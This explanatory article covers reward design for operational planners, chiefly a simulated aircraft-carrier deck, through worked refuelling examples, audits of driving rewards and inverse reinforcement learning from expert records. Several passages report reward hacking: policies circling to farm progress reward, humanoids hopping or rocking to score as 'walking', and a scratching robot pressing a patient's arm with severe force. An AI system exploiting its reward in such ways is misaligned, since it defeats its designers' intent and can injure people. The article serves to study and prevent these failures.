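# Hand-specified and learned reward functions in operational planners, and how to check a learned policy against what operators want

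## What an operational planner optimises, and for whom

An operational planner is software that proposes schedules, routes or courses of action to the people who run an operation. It might suggest which aircraft should land next, in what order a van should visit its customers, or which patient should go into which operating theatre. To choose among the possible plans the software needs a way of scoring them. The score comes from its reward function, a formula that adds up the good and bad in everything a plan leads to. (Scheduling engineers more often write a cost and minimise it, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed.)

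A hand-specified reward is a formula that people write directly, choosing what to count and how much weight to give it. A learned reward is a formula that an algorithm fits to the recorded decisions of experienced people. Either way, the formula determines what the planner recommends, so it is important that it matches what the planner's users want.

### A proposal that someone can refuse

Much of this work is scheduling, which Kolisch and Briskorn, in their part of *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), define as the allocation of resources to tasks over time. A schedule gives each task's start and finish times and the resources assigned to it. Planning horizons usually run from a few hours to several months, but runways need shorter ones. The runway planner in *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) looks only 20 to 30 minutes ahead. It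 must assign each aircraft a runway, a place in that runway's sequence, and a landing or takeoff time. First come, first served is the easiest order for controllers, but a different order can save time because the safe gap between two aircraft depends on their weights and on which goes first. Even ten aircraft on one runway can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, too many to compare by hand.

Even so, most planners of this kind are decision aids. The software proposes a plan, and an operator, the person responsible for the operation, accepts, changes or rejects it. Officials still describe the newest planners this way. Taylor (2026), in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, reports plans for software that recommends courses of action while the commander keeps the hard decisions. Futurism's *America Trembles as Transportation Secretary Announces Plans for Air Traffic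 Controllers* reports that the US transportation secretary has promised that a $12 billion flight-scheduling system will not replace the people who manage the airspace. These are only announcements, and neither shows how often anyone will overrule the software in practice.

There are good reasons to keep a human planner. One is that some knowledge never reaches the computer. Jason Ryan, who worked on a planner for aircraft carriers at MIT, gave MIT News the example of a pilot with a history of shaky landings. Someone who knows that history may move the pilot up the landing order, to leave time for another try if the first fails. Another reason is that algorithms can be brittle. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports that when a crew member stepped inside the warning line around a catapult, the team's algorithm treated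 the catapult as permanently lost and planned without it, whereas a human planner assumes the crew member will move. In those early tests the mistake made the computer-assisted schedules slower than the manual ones, though the team's fuller tests, published in 2013, found no difference in mission time for the same kind of scenario.

The operator's veto also changes what counts as a good plan. *A Human-Interactive Course of Action Planner for Aircraft Carrier Deck Operations* (Michini and How, 2011), from the same MIT project, requires the planner's schedules in ordinary conditions to be close to what the operator would have done. Michini and How argue that an operator who finds the everyday suggestions strange won't trust the planner and is unlikely to follow it in an emergency, when its advice might matter most. The planner therefore has to run the deck well and also schedule much as the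 operator would, and these aims may conflict.

### The carrier deck

The deck of an aircraft carrier is a good running example because many of its uses conflict. It has four catapults for launching aircraft. Catapults 1 and 2 often have aircraft parked on them, and the crew must move these before launching. The crew uses catapults 3 and 4 more often, but they overlap the landing strip, so nobody can launch from them while aircraft are landing.

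In the missions Michini and How describe, a parked aircraft goes to a refuelling station, then to a catapult, and launches before a deadline. After its mission it returns to the Marshal stack, a queue of aircraft circling at different altitudes a few miles from the ship, where the lowest aircraft lands next. On landing it must catch one of the wires stretched across the strip. If it misses, it takes off again and rejoins the queue with less fuel.

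Unexpected events can ruin the current schedule within seconds. A catapult may fail and take an unpredictable time to repair, the arresting gear may jam, someone may walk onto the landing strip and force an approaching aircraft to turn back, or an aircraft in the air may start leaking fuel. A broken landing strip is especially bad because the aircraft waiting to land keep burning fuel.

People have long handled all this around a table. The U.S. Navy describes the "Ouija board" as a waist-high, six-foot replica of the deck, on which aircraft handlers move small cutouts and use coloured pins to mark the aircraft that need fuel or maintenance. NAVAIR's *Aviation Data Management and Control System* presents the Navy's electronic alternative chiefly as a way to share and display the position of aircraft and the state of fuel, weapons and launch equipment, rather than to choose what to do about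 them.

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report that flight operations at sea showed the greatest tension between safety and efficiency of any activity their group had studied. They add that no one on or off the ship can know every task that goes into flying safely and on time. More recently, *MAFIG* (2026) tests software for rebuilding disrupted schedules in a port, in a warehouse and on a carrier deck, and rates the deck the most structurally complex of the three.

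### States, actions and rewards

To plan for such a place, Michini and How turn it into a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of decisions taken one after another under uncertainty. It has these parts:

- a set of states S, each a complete description of the situation as far as the model goes;
- a set of actions A, such as sending an aircraft to catapult 2;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
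- a reward function R(s), which gives each state a score;
- a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A full specification also includes the probability of each starting state. For the deck, a state records each aircraft's location (nine possible), its fuel (six levels) and whether it has priority, as well as whether each catapult and the landing strip works. The transition probabilities represent randomness. For example, an aircraft on approach usually reaches the strip but sometimes misses the wires and goes back to the stack.

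"Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action. This is convenient, but the plan cannot take account of anything the state leaves out. The state does not record how nervous the pilot is, for example, so the planner cannot allow for it.

A policy, usually written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. If following it leads through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted return is

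R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … = Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ)

and the optimal policy is the one with the highest return on average over all the random things that might happen. With γ = 0.98, the value Michini and How use, a reward 34 steps away counts for about half as much as the same reward now.

This leaves the question of where R comes from. Nobody can score the states one by one. Each aircraft has 9 × 6 × 2 = 108 possible conditions, and the four catapults and the strip add 2⁵ combinations, so five aircraft give about 500 billion states. The usual way out is to score a handful of measured properties, called features, and add them up:

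R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, such as the number of airborne aircraft low on fuel, and w is the list of weights. A negative weight marks something to avoid. The transition probabilities describe how the deck behaves, while the weights set how much each feature matters, so two planners with the same model of the deck but different weights can recommend quite different schedules.

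The heavy computation happens in advance. When the operator wants a plan, the software sets the model to the current state of the deck, runs the policy forward until every aircraft has landed and parked, and presents the resulting sequence as the schedule. For ten aircraft or fewer, this typically takes less than five seconds. The real deck will diverge from the simulated one, and this is fast enough to plan again whenever it does.

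Learning from people starts with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the decisions a person (the demonstrator) took in them. The demonstrator may not be an experienced operator. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or at least likely. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state without inferring a reward function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) classes both as imitation learning.

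### To refuel or not to refuel

An example with invented numbers will show how a weight affects a decision. An aircraft is waiting to launch with its tanks half full. If the crew refuels it first, the mission takes 50 minutes and carries a 0.1% risk of a crash. If they skip refuelling, the mission takes 45 minutes and the risk is 1%.

Let the reward be minus the number of minutes, minus w times the probability of a crash. This is the linear reward again, with two features, time and crashes, and no discounting for simplicity. The weight on a crash, w, is now a single number. Refuelling scores −50 − 0.001w and skipping scores −45 − 0.01w, so refuelling scores higher only if 0.009w > 5, or w is greater than about 556.

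| Plan | Minutes | Crash risk | Reward if w = 100 | Reward if w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel first | 50 | 0.1% | −50.1 | −51 |
| Skip refuelling | 45 | 1% | −46 | −55 |

Since the reward counts in minutes, w is the number of minutes the planner treats as equal to one crash. The tipping point is 556 minutes, a little over nine hours. Almost anyone asked how many minutes a crash is equal to would choose a far larger number, and the planner would refuel. But people on a deck don't normally think of a lost aircraft in minutes, and an engineer who sets w to 100 because it looks like a heavy penalty next to 1 will get a planner that never refuels.

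The choice is plausible because refuelling before launch is optional in Michini and How's simulated deck. They recorded both a cautious style of play that includes refuelling and a hurried one that often skips it.

### Doing, wanting and serving

Saying that the right w is the operators' own could mean several things. It could be the w that matches their recorded decisions, the w that matches what they say they want when interviewed or given settings to adjust, or the w that serves the operation, judged by whether aircraft launch on time, none are lost and nobody is hurt. These can differ. For example, a handler could skip refuelling whenever a launch deadline is near, sincerely tell an interviewer that safety comes first, and overestimate or underestimate the crash risk.

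Learned rewards start from what operators do, while hand-specified rewards usually start from what somebody says they want. Neither starts from results, which are hard to obtain on the carrier deck. Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, found little or no data on daily deck operations and no standard way to judge their quality, so they devised nine measures of their own.

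Operators' stated wishes were easier to collect. In the 2011 paper by Ryan and colleagues, the operator ranks airborne aircraft, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles by importance, and the planner turns the ranking into the weights of its objective. For the 2013 paper, the team consulted more than two dozen experienced naval personnel and drew nine rules of thumb from the interviews, such as changing the schedule as little as possible and saving time without jeopardising safety. The Navy had neither written these rules down nor evaluated them. Rochlin and colleagues had similarly observed in the 1980s that carrier crews seldom articulate or analyse much of what they know.

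Ryan and colleagues then compared the experts' rules with an optimiser, a program that minimised the total completion time of all tasks, weighted by each aircraft's priority, within fixed safety limits. In one simulated scenario, twenty aircraft were returning, one with a fuel leak and another with a hydraulic fault. Following the rules, the person at the controls moved the leaking aircraft up 11 places in the landing order. The optimiser moved it up one place, which was enough to keep it within its fuel limit. Over 30 runs with each method, the mission averaged 55.5 minutes with the rules and 54.4 with the optimiser, and violations of the fuel limits did not differ.

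On those figures the optimiser served the operation slightly better, and the experts' caution added about a minute. Ryan and colleagues suggest that deck schedules may have more slack than the experts assume, but warn that operators may trust a planner less if it removes their safety margin. Thirty runs are also a poor test of caution, because the extra ten places guard against rare disasters. A disaster with a 1% chance per mission would not occur in 30 missions about 74% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how much time the margin takes, but not whether the protection justifies the delay.

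The optimiser did not always beat the experts' rules, even on its own objective. In a harder scenario, with two urgent launches in the middle of the landings, it reshuffled almost the whole landing order. Each change added a little time that its model did not include, and the mission took 47.2 minutes, compared with 45.9 under the experts' rules, one of which was to change as little as possible.

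## Writing a reward function by hand, and where it goes wrong

The optimiser lost that last scenario because of extra time that was a side effect of how the simulated deck worked, and nobody had included that time in the objective. Hand-written rewards often fail like this. Each term looks reasonable, but a weight is wrong, a term is missing, or there is a case that nobody tried.

### The usual procedure

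An engineer who writes a reward function by hand usually works in a loop:

1. List the features to count, such as minutes taken, crashes and aircraft low on fuel.
2. Choose a weight for each.
3. Run an algorithm that finds the best policy for that reward, or something close to it.
4. Watch what the policy does, normally in a simulator.
5. If the behaviour looks wrong, change the features or weights and go back to step 3.

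*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares ways of automating this loop, mentions its joking name, "graduate student descent". (Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, by many small corrections.)

The loop is common. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, in which software learns a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. Eight of the papers explain how the researchers arrived at their reward. In all eight, the researchers started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove well enough. Outside driving research, Michini and How tried a hand-picked reward on the carrier deck, and Google's engineers hand-tuned penalties for routes on its maps.

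### Adding minutes to crashes

A weighted sum adds quantities with different units, so each weight is also an exchange rate. In the refuelling example, w was the number of minutes that count as equal to one crash, and the tipping point was 556. If one engineer sets w to 300, skipping refuelling scores −48 and refuelling scores −50.3, so the planner skips it. If another sets w to 600, skipping scores −51 and refuelling scores −50.6, so the planner refuels. Both weights look like stiff penalties, and neither engineer could tell from the numbers alone that they lead to opposite plans.

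Published rewards contain stranger exchange rates. The reward that came with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, gives the car 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. As Knox and colleagues set it out, total collision damage costs 0.00002 points, which is what the car earns by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. (A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever it would have earned afterwards.)

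One remedy is to express every outcome in money. Knox and colleagues point out that governments already do this for deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a crash on the deck would kill one pilot, and we ignore the cost of the aircraft, then refuelling, which lowers the crash risk by 0.9 percentage points, is worth 0.009 × $11.6 million, or about $104,000. Skipping it would make sense only if the five minutes saved were worth more than that, or roughly $21,000 a minute. A navy might choose a different value for a life, but its officers could at least debate the figure. Some outcomes are harder to price, such as breaking a traffic law, where the penalty might be a fine, a day in court or time in prison.

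### What the carrier program left out

Anything a reward function leaves out has no direct effect on a policy's score. If a driving reward includes progress but not passenger comfort, the highest-scoring policy may accelerate and brake hard enough to make passengers ill.

The comparison by Ryan and colleagues shows how much a careful team can leave out. Their optimiser was an integer program, a type of optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Here they were yes-or-no choices: does aircraft i start task j at time step k? The program looked for the schedule with the lowest value of

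Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢCᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the priority of aircraft i, from 1 to 5, and Cᵢⱼ is the time at which it finishes task j. The team also wrote hard constraints, conditions that every schedule must meet. For example, an aircraft with a leak must start its landing before a set time, and neighbouring catapults cannot launch together.

The team tested the program against the nine expert rules in three scenarios, with 30 runs of each method in each scenario. In the simplest, twenty aircraft were preparing to launch when catapult 3 failed permanently. Parked aircraft already blocked catapult 1. Both methods divided the aircraft evenly between the two remaining catapults, and the missions took about equally long. But the program's plans kept the crew busy about a minute longer per person.

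Ryan and colleagues think this happened because the program ignored where crew members were standing and used an average arrival time instead. The experts' rules came from years of watching people move around a deck, so they allowed for crew positions without mentioning them. The team left these positions out because a program that tracked each crew member would have been too slow to replan in real time.

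Two other things were missing. One was the cost of reordering, which hurt the program in the hardest scenario. The other was caution. The program had to land a leaking aircraft before it reached its fuel limit, and it scored better for landing the aircraft sooner, because a leak gave the aircraft top priority. But nothing in the objective stood for the risk of running out of fuel, so the program could give up some of the safety margin to save time elsewhere. Nor did it consider that an aircraft with a hydraulic fault might crash on landing and close the strip for half an hour or more while the others burned fuel. The experts' rules send such an aircraft towards the back of the queue for this reason. (The program moved it back six places anyway, and the rules moved it back seven.)

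Over the three scenarios, the rules did better on 11 of the 17 measures compared, the program did better on 3, and the other 3 showed no difference. These counts overstate the gap, because many of the differences were small and the measures overlap. For example, an aircraft that waits longer to land is also active for longer. On total mission time, each method did better in one scenario and they tied in the third. The program was better by about a minute in the moderate scenario, which included the fuel leak and the hydraulic fault, and it also cut the aircraft's combined waiting time there from 223 minutes to 209.

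A better solver would probably have changed little, because the team's found the best possible schedule in the moderate scenario and came within about 2% of it in the other two. Ryan and colleagues suggest working on the objective instead, by adding the experts' rules to the program as constraints or alternative goals.

### Rewarding a stand-in

Designers often reward something that usually goes along with what they want, because it is easier to measure or gives the learner more frequent feedback. In 13 of the 19 driving papers, Knox and colleagues found rewards for how the car drove, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes, rather than for the results. This is called reward shaping. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. One team, which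 trained its cars in a racing video game, admitted that the cars took worse racing lines partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Some stand-ins have loopholes. In a well-known example, a learner rewarded for progress can collect the reward repeatedly by going round in circles. Similarly, a deck planner that earned points for each refuelling could keep sending one aircraft back to the fuel station. Knox and colleagues found no loophole this blatant in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had noticed any such behaviour and adjusted the reward to remove it.

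Even a sensible measure of progress can make a poor reward function. Suppose a taxi's reward is the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then gets the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer the one that cancels.

The usual advice, found in two standard textbooks, is to reward outcomes and leave the method to the algorithm. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) advises nearly the opposite, that designers be specific about how they want the outcome achieved. Its reason is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well in a way its designer did not intend.

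The two lessons are compatible on the carrier deck. The operators have to carry out the plan, so they want a schedule they recognise, and Michini and How count that as one of the desired outcomes. By contrast, hardly anyone cares about keeping to the centre of a lane for its own sake.

### Tuning to the cases someone watched

Suppose the engineer who chose w = 300 tests the planner only on bad days, when the landing strip keeps failing and returning aircraft have to circle. The crash risk rises to 4% without refuelling and 0.3% with it, while the mission times stay the same. Refuelling now scores higher if 0.037w > 5, or w is greater than about 135.

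| Conditions | Weight | Skip refuelling | Refuel first | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 300 | −48 | −50.3 | Skip |
| Ordinary day | 600 | −51 | −50.6 | Refuel |
| Strip failures | 300 | −57 | −50.9 | Refuel |
| Strip failures | 600 | −69 | −51.8 | Refuel |

The engineer sees the planner refuel on every bad day tested and approves the weight, but on the next ordinary day the planner skips refueling. Testing more bad days would not have revealed the problem, because every weight above 135 gives the same plan on all of them.

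Difficult conditions were the less useful test here, and the same can happen in more realistic problems. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes software that chooses which driving situation a designer should look at next. In experiments with a simulated designer, it led to better reward functions than choosing situations at random or choosing those that looked hardest. One revealing case was a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed.

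*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by Booth and colleagues (2023) for the point that this kind of tuning is laborious and error-prone even for experts. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the policies they watched while tuning, so its behaviour may change even in familiar situations.

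In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues handle an imperfect reward by treating it as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If the engineer wrote w = 300 with only strip failures in mind, the software should infer little more than that the intended w is above 135. On an ordinary day, some weights in that range favour skipping and others favour refuelling.

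When the evidence leaves such a gap, their planner avoids risk. A simple version compares the plans' lowest possible scores. If w could be anything from 135 to 1,000, skipping might score as low as −55, but refuelling could score no lower than −51, so the planner refuels. Their experiments suggest that the approach can reduce the harmful side effects of a badly specified reward. It will also make the planner cautious in some cases where the designer saw no danger. And, as Knox and colleagues note, methods of this kind have traditionally adjusted only the weights, so somebody still has to choose the features.

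*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method that requires more from the designer, who writes a separate reward for each situation. The software then infers a common reward from all of them. An engineer who had to make the planner refuel on both ordinary and bad days would have discovered that 300 was too low.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues wrote eight checks for the common failures. Failing any of the first four in the table means the reward has a flaw, while failing any of the others is only a warning. They examined ten of the 19 papers in detail and could calculate the necessary scores for nine of those ten.

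| Check | Sign of trouble | In the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | People clearly prefer one plan, but it scores lower | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | The reward tolerates more risk than people would | None of 9 demands safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
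| Learnable loophole | The policy misbehaves and earns more by doing so | One mild case, the racing cars that kept to the middle |
| Missing attribute | The reward omits something people care about | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same harm | No count; collision penalties and repair costs can overlap |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the policy looked right | 8 of the 8 whose authors described the process |
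| Incomplete description | Readers cannot reconstruct the full problem | 9 of 10 |

The preference check needs only two imagined trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Under the CARLA reward, a one-kilometre trip with a crash in the middle scores 501 and staying parked scores 0. (One of the seven rewards that fail comes from a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

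The indifference check adds a third trip, one that succeeds, and asks how likely success must be before driving scores the same as staying put. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the probability of success, the indifference point is the p for which

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

One of the rewards was for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car which never moves runs into the 20-second time limit. The three trips then score as follows:

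- success: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8;
- a crash halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1;
- staying put: −1.

Solving −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. A car that crashes on nearly one attempt in six therefore still earns more reward on average by crossing than by waiting. Since the crossing is about 20 metres long, this is a crash every 110 metres. For crossing to earn more than waiting only when the car crashes at most once in 10,000 crossings, the penalty would have to be about 18,000 instead of 10.

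Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 would count as acceptable, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. One argument for such leniency is that a learner starts out driving badly and may learn never to move if the crash penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

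The same check would help on the carrier deck. With w = 300, saving five minutes is worth an extra crash risk of 5/300, or one in sixty. An engineer could ask an experienced handler whether finishing each mission five minutes sooner is worth one extra crash in every sixty missions. That question is much easier to answer than what w should be.

Some of these checks are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. Nobody can list every way a reward might encourage bad driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the preference check into a metric of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The paper warns that the metric may mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what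 they really believe.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the work in the loop. The model receives a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. Other software trains a policy on each one and reports the results, and the model revises the most promising candidate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round by Eureka, a 2024 system, on a button-pressing task. Eureka wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

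According to the same paper, rewards written this way typically far outperform those written by people. In its own experiments, which compared six automated methods on simulated robots, REvolve, a 2025 method that evolves a population of rewards, came first on three of the four groups of tasks. Only four of the 30 refinements to the loop that the researchers tried clearly helped. Extra rounds brought diminishing gains, probably because the models were mostly adjusting the coefficients of a weighted sum, much as a human engineer would.

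High scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers, a very small number of raters, watched recordings of the policies and rated them. On the humanoid robot tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies that earned about as much for "walking" and "crawling" by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Another task showed a problem that did not depend on the raters' judgment. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

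None of these tasks involves scheduling, so they don't show how well a language model would write a reward for a carrier deck. An automatically written reward also still needs a good test. An automated loop can try many more rewards than an engineer can, and if it selects them by a flawed score, it has more chances to find one that exploits the flaw.

### The case for writing it by hand

Despite these problems, a hand-written reward has the advantage that people can read it. Knox and colleagues could work out what the driving rewards would favour, years after their publication, with little more than the formulas and some arithmetic. They did have to request details missing from nine papers, so outsiders can audit a reward only if its designers publish all of it.

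Writing a reward function by hand also requires no records of past decisions. This mattered on the carrier deck, where Ryan and colleagues had experienced people to interview but almost no data.

Hard limits are another advantage. Enough saved minutes will outweigh any finite penalty, but they can't override a constraint. If the engineer in the refuelling example forbade any plan with a crash risk above 0.5%, the planner would refuel on an ordinary day whatever the value of w. Someone still has to choose the 0.5%, but an operator can understand that number and object to it.

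Finally, people can write a reward for something better than current practice. Ryan and colleagues' program saved a minute in the moderate scenario because it did not share the experts' habit of landing a leaking aircraft as early as possible. A planner that learned from those experts would probably have kept the habit, whether or not it was worth the time. This advantage matters more given the Navy's plans for unmanned aircraft. Ryan and colleagues expect the old rules may need to change for aircraft with different abilities, and an engineer can write down what those aircraft should achieve before anyone has handled them.

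## What recorded expert decisions contain and what they leave out

An engineer can write down only the goals that somebody can put into words, and experienced people often can't describe the trade-offs they make every day. In spaceflight, for example, teams of specialists plan a spacecraft's manoeuvres, balancing immediate and long-term objectives while avoiding collisions and controlling where the thruster exhaust goes. Elliott, Bosanac and colleagues at the University of Colorado found it hard to translate all this into one formula, so in *Apprenticeship Learning for Maneuver Design in Multi-Body Systems* they suggest inferring the goal from the manoeuvres.

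In their own experiment, the "expert" was an automatic controller that minimised a weighted sum of nine squared quantities, so they knew the right answer. From 50 simulated rendezvous trajectories, the algorithm correctly found that position errors mattered most and thrust mattered least, but it made one of the velocity weights about 250 times too large. A human planner would presumably be harder to learn from, because nobody knows which quantities to include.

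Another reason to learn from records is that many real systems now collect data that can serve as demonstrations, as Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Operators may also trust a plan more if it resembles their own, as Michini and How argue for the carrier deck. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) reports that the results of automated methods in air traffic control often contradict how controllers work, and that researchers are increasingly learning from historical traffic instead.

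### From the hospital ward to the training set

A log needs a good deal of work before an algorithm can learn from it. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the steps for MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised critical-care records from a Boston hospital. It covers more than 40,000 patients. The researchers wanted to study how clinicians treat dangerously low blood pressure, so they did the following:

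1. They kept adults aged 18 to 80 who spent at least 24 hours in intensive care and had an average arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or below.
2. They described each patient's state, hour by hour, with 14 measurements, such as blood pressure, heart rate and urine output, plus the time.
3. They sorted the treatments into four actions: nothing, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), a rapid dose of intravenous fluid, or both.
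4. They joined each state and action to the state that followed.

This left 1,684 admissions and about 100,000 records, or roughly 59 per admission.

Each step loses information. The 24-hour minimum excludes patients who died or left intensive care on the first day. The four actions don't distinguish a small dose from a large one. If a nurse noticed that a patient looked worse, the training set includes this only to the extent that it shows up in the 14 measurements.

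Air traffic data has other gaps. *Multi-label Classification of Aircraft Heading Changes Using Neural Network to Resolve Conflicts* (2021) reports that each control station decides what to store and that stations generally keep flight paths confidential. The researchers instead simulated pairs of converging aircraft and kept only the five minutes before the software detected each conflict. A model trained on this data cannot use anything a controller would have noticed earlier. Google's engineers also filtered the recorded trips they used to learn routes. Hardly any recorded decisions existed for the carrier deck, so Michini and How recorded people playing a simulated version.

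### Things the expert knew

Benac and colleagues give an example in which treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is better for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose correctly, but the log omits blood pressure. Ordinary IRL might conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, but the records are equally consistent with doctors who are always right and a log that is incomplete.

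The same gap can distort an inferred weight. In the earlier refuelling example, a carrier handler who treats a crash as equal to 300 minutes should refuel when the landing strip keeps failing and skip refuelling on ordinary days. If the log leaves out the state of the strip and the software uses ordinary risks throughout, the decisions to refuel look like mistakes, or the software may infer a weight near the tipping point of 556, where either choice is reasonable. The true weight of 300 explains every decision once the state of the strip is taken into account.

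Benac and colleagues try to measure how much information might be missing. Their method first fits one reward function, r, to all the patients. It then freezes r and gives each patient a personal correction:

r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₖₐ

The recorded state is x and the action is a. The μₖ are reference points among the possible states, and κ is close to 1 when x is near a reference point and close to 0 when it is far away. Each zₖₐ is a correction that raises or lowers the appeal of action a near point k, for that patient only. The software searches for small corrections that make the clinicians' actions appear nearly optimal. The measure of missing information is the average size of these corrections, calculated by summing the absolute values of z.

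They checked the measure on simulated journeys in which a hidden instruction told the traveller to turn left or right. The average size was 1.2 with one turn, 1.1 with two turns governed by the same instruction, and 2.7 with two independent instructions. So the measure increased with the amount of hidden information rather than the number of turns.

On the hospital data, the researchers hid some of the measurements and compared the results:

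| What the software could use | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with corrections | Average size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Time and all 14 measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Adding the weakly predictive measurements hardly changed the size of the corrections, while adding the useful ones more than halved it. The remaining 5.6 could reflect what clinicians saw at the bedside, but the higher accuracy doesn't prove this, because the software fits each patient's correction to the same actions it then explains. A careless clinician's decisions would need corrections too. The size of the corrections measures how much information would have to be missing if we assume the clinicians were nearly always right.

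A carrier could fill some of these gaps by logging more, such as where crew members stand or which pilots have had trouble landing. But someone has to enter this information during a busy operation, and pilots may object to some of it. The algorithm also needs more demonstrations when features are added, and better logging won't fill the gaps in old records.

### Choices that were not choices

A handler never launches aircraft from catapult 3 during landings, because the catapult overlaps the landing strip. This reveals nothing about the handler's priorities, since when only one action is possible, every set of weights fits that action equally well. But software that doesn't know the rule might infer that the handler strongly dislikes catapult 3.

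Recording equipment can also make one decision look like many. In a fuller study published in 2021, Likmeta's team recorded ten people driving on a simulated three-lane motorway. The simulator took ten readings a second, and each lane change lasted three seconds and could not be interrupted, so one decision produced 30 readings. The researchers therefore applied the whole lane-change penalty at the start of each change.

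Engineers can exclude forced choices by listing the actions available in each state and learning only from states with more than one available action. This takes time and leaves fewer records to learn from. It also depends on experts mentioning rules so familiar that they no longer notice them.

### Mistakes and mistaken beliefs

Experts may decide badly even when they are free to choose. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) note in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that most methods of learning from demonstrations assume the demonstrator is ideal or nearly so. But people have limited knowledge and biased beliefs, and in the recorded decisions a biased belief can look like an unusual priority.

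Suppose our handler, still with a weight of 300, thinks that skipping refuelling on an ordinary day carries a 2% crash risk, when the true risk is 1%. Refuelling then seems worthwhile for any weight above 263, so the handler refuels. Software that uses the true risks will infer from this decision a weight above 556. If an engineer later shows the handler the correct risks, the handler will start skipping refuelling, but the planner will keep recommending it.

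Jarrett and colleagues propose estimating people's beliefs and limitations along with their goals. This is more realistic, but it allows more explanations for the same decision. A handler might order refuelling because they put a high weight on avoiding a crash or because they overestimate the risk of one, and it may not be possible to tell which from the log alone. Interviewers could help by asking handlers how likely they think a crash is.

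Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take a different approach, for cases where several people demonstrate a task and none does it perfectly. For each demonstrator, someone states how far from optimal that person's decisions might be. The method keeps every reward function under which the person's loss is within this limit:

best possible score − demonstrator's score ≤ ε

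It then keeps only the reward functions that satisfy the limits for all the demonstrators.

With the refuelling numbers, suppose handler A refuels on an ordinary day and we allow an error of up to one minute's worth of reward. Then 5 − 0.009w ≤ 1, so w is at least about 444. Handler B skips refuelling, and we allow an error of up to two minutes. Then 0.009w − 5 ≤ 2, so w is at most about 778. Together, these opposite decisions narrow w to between about 444 and 778.

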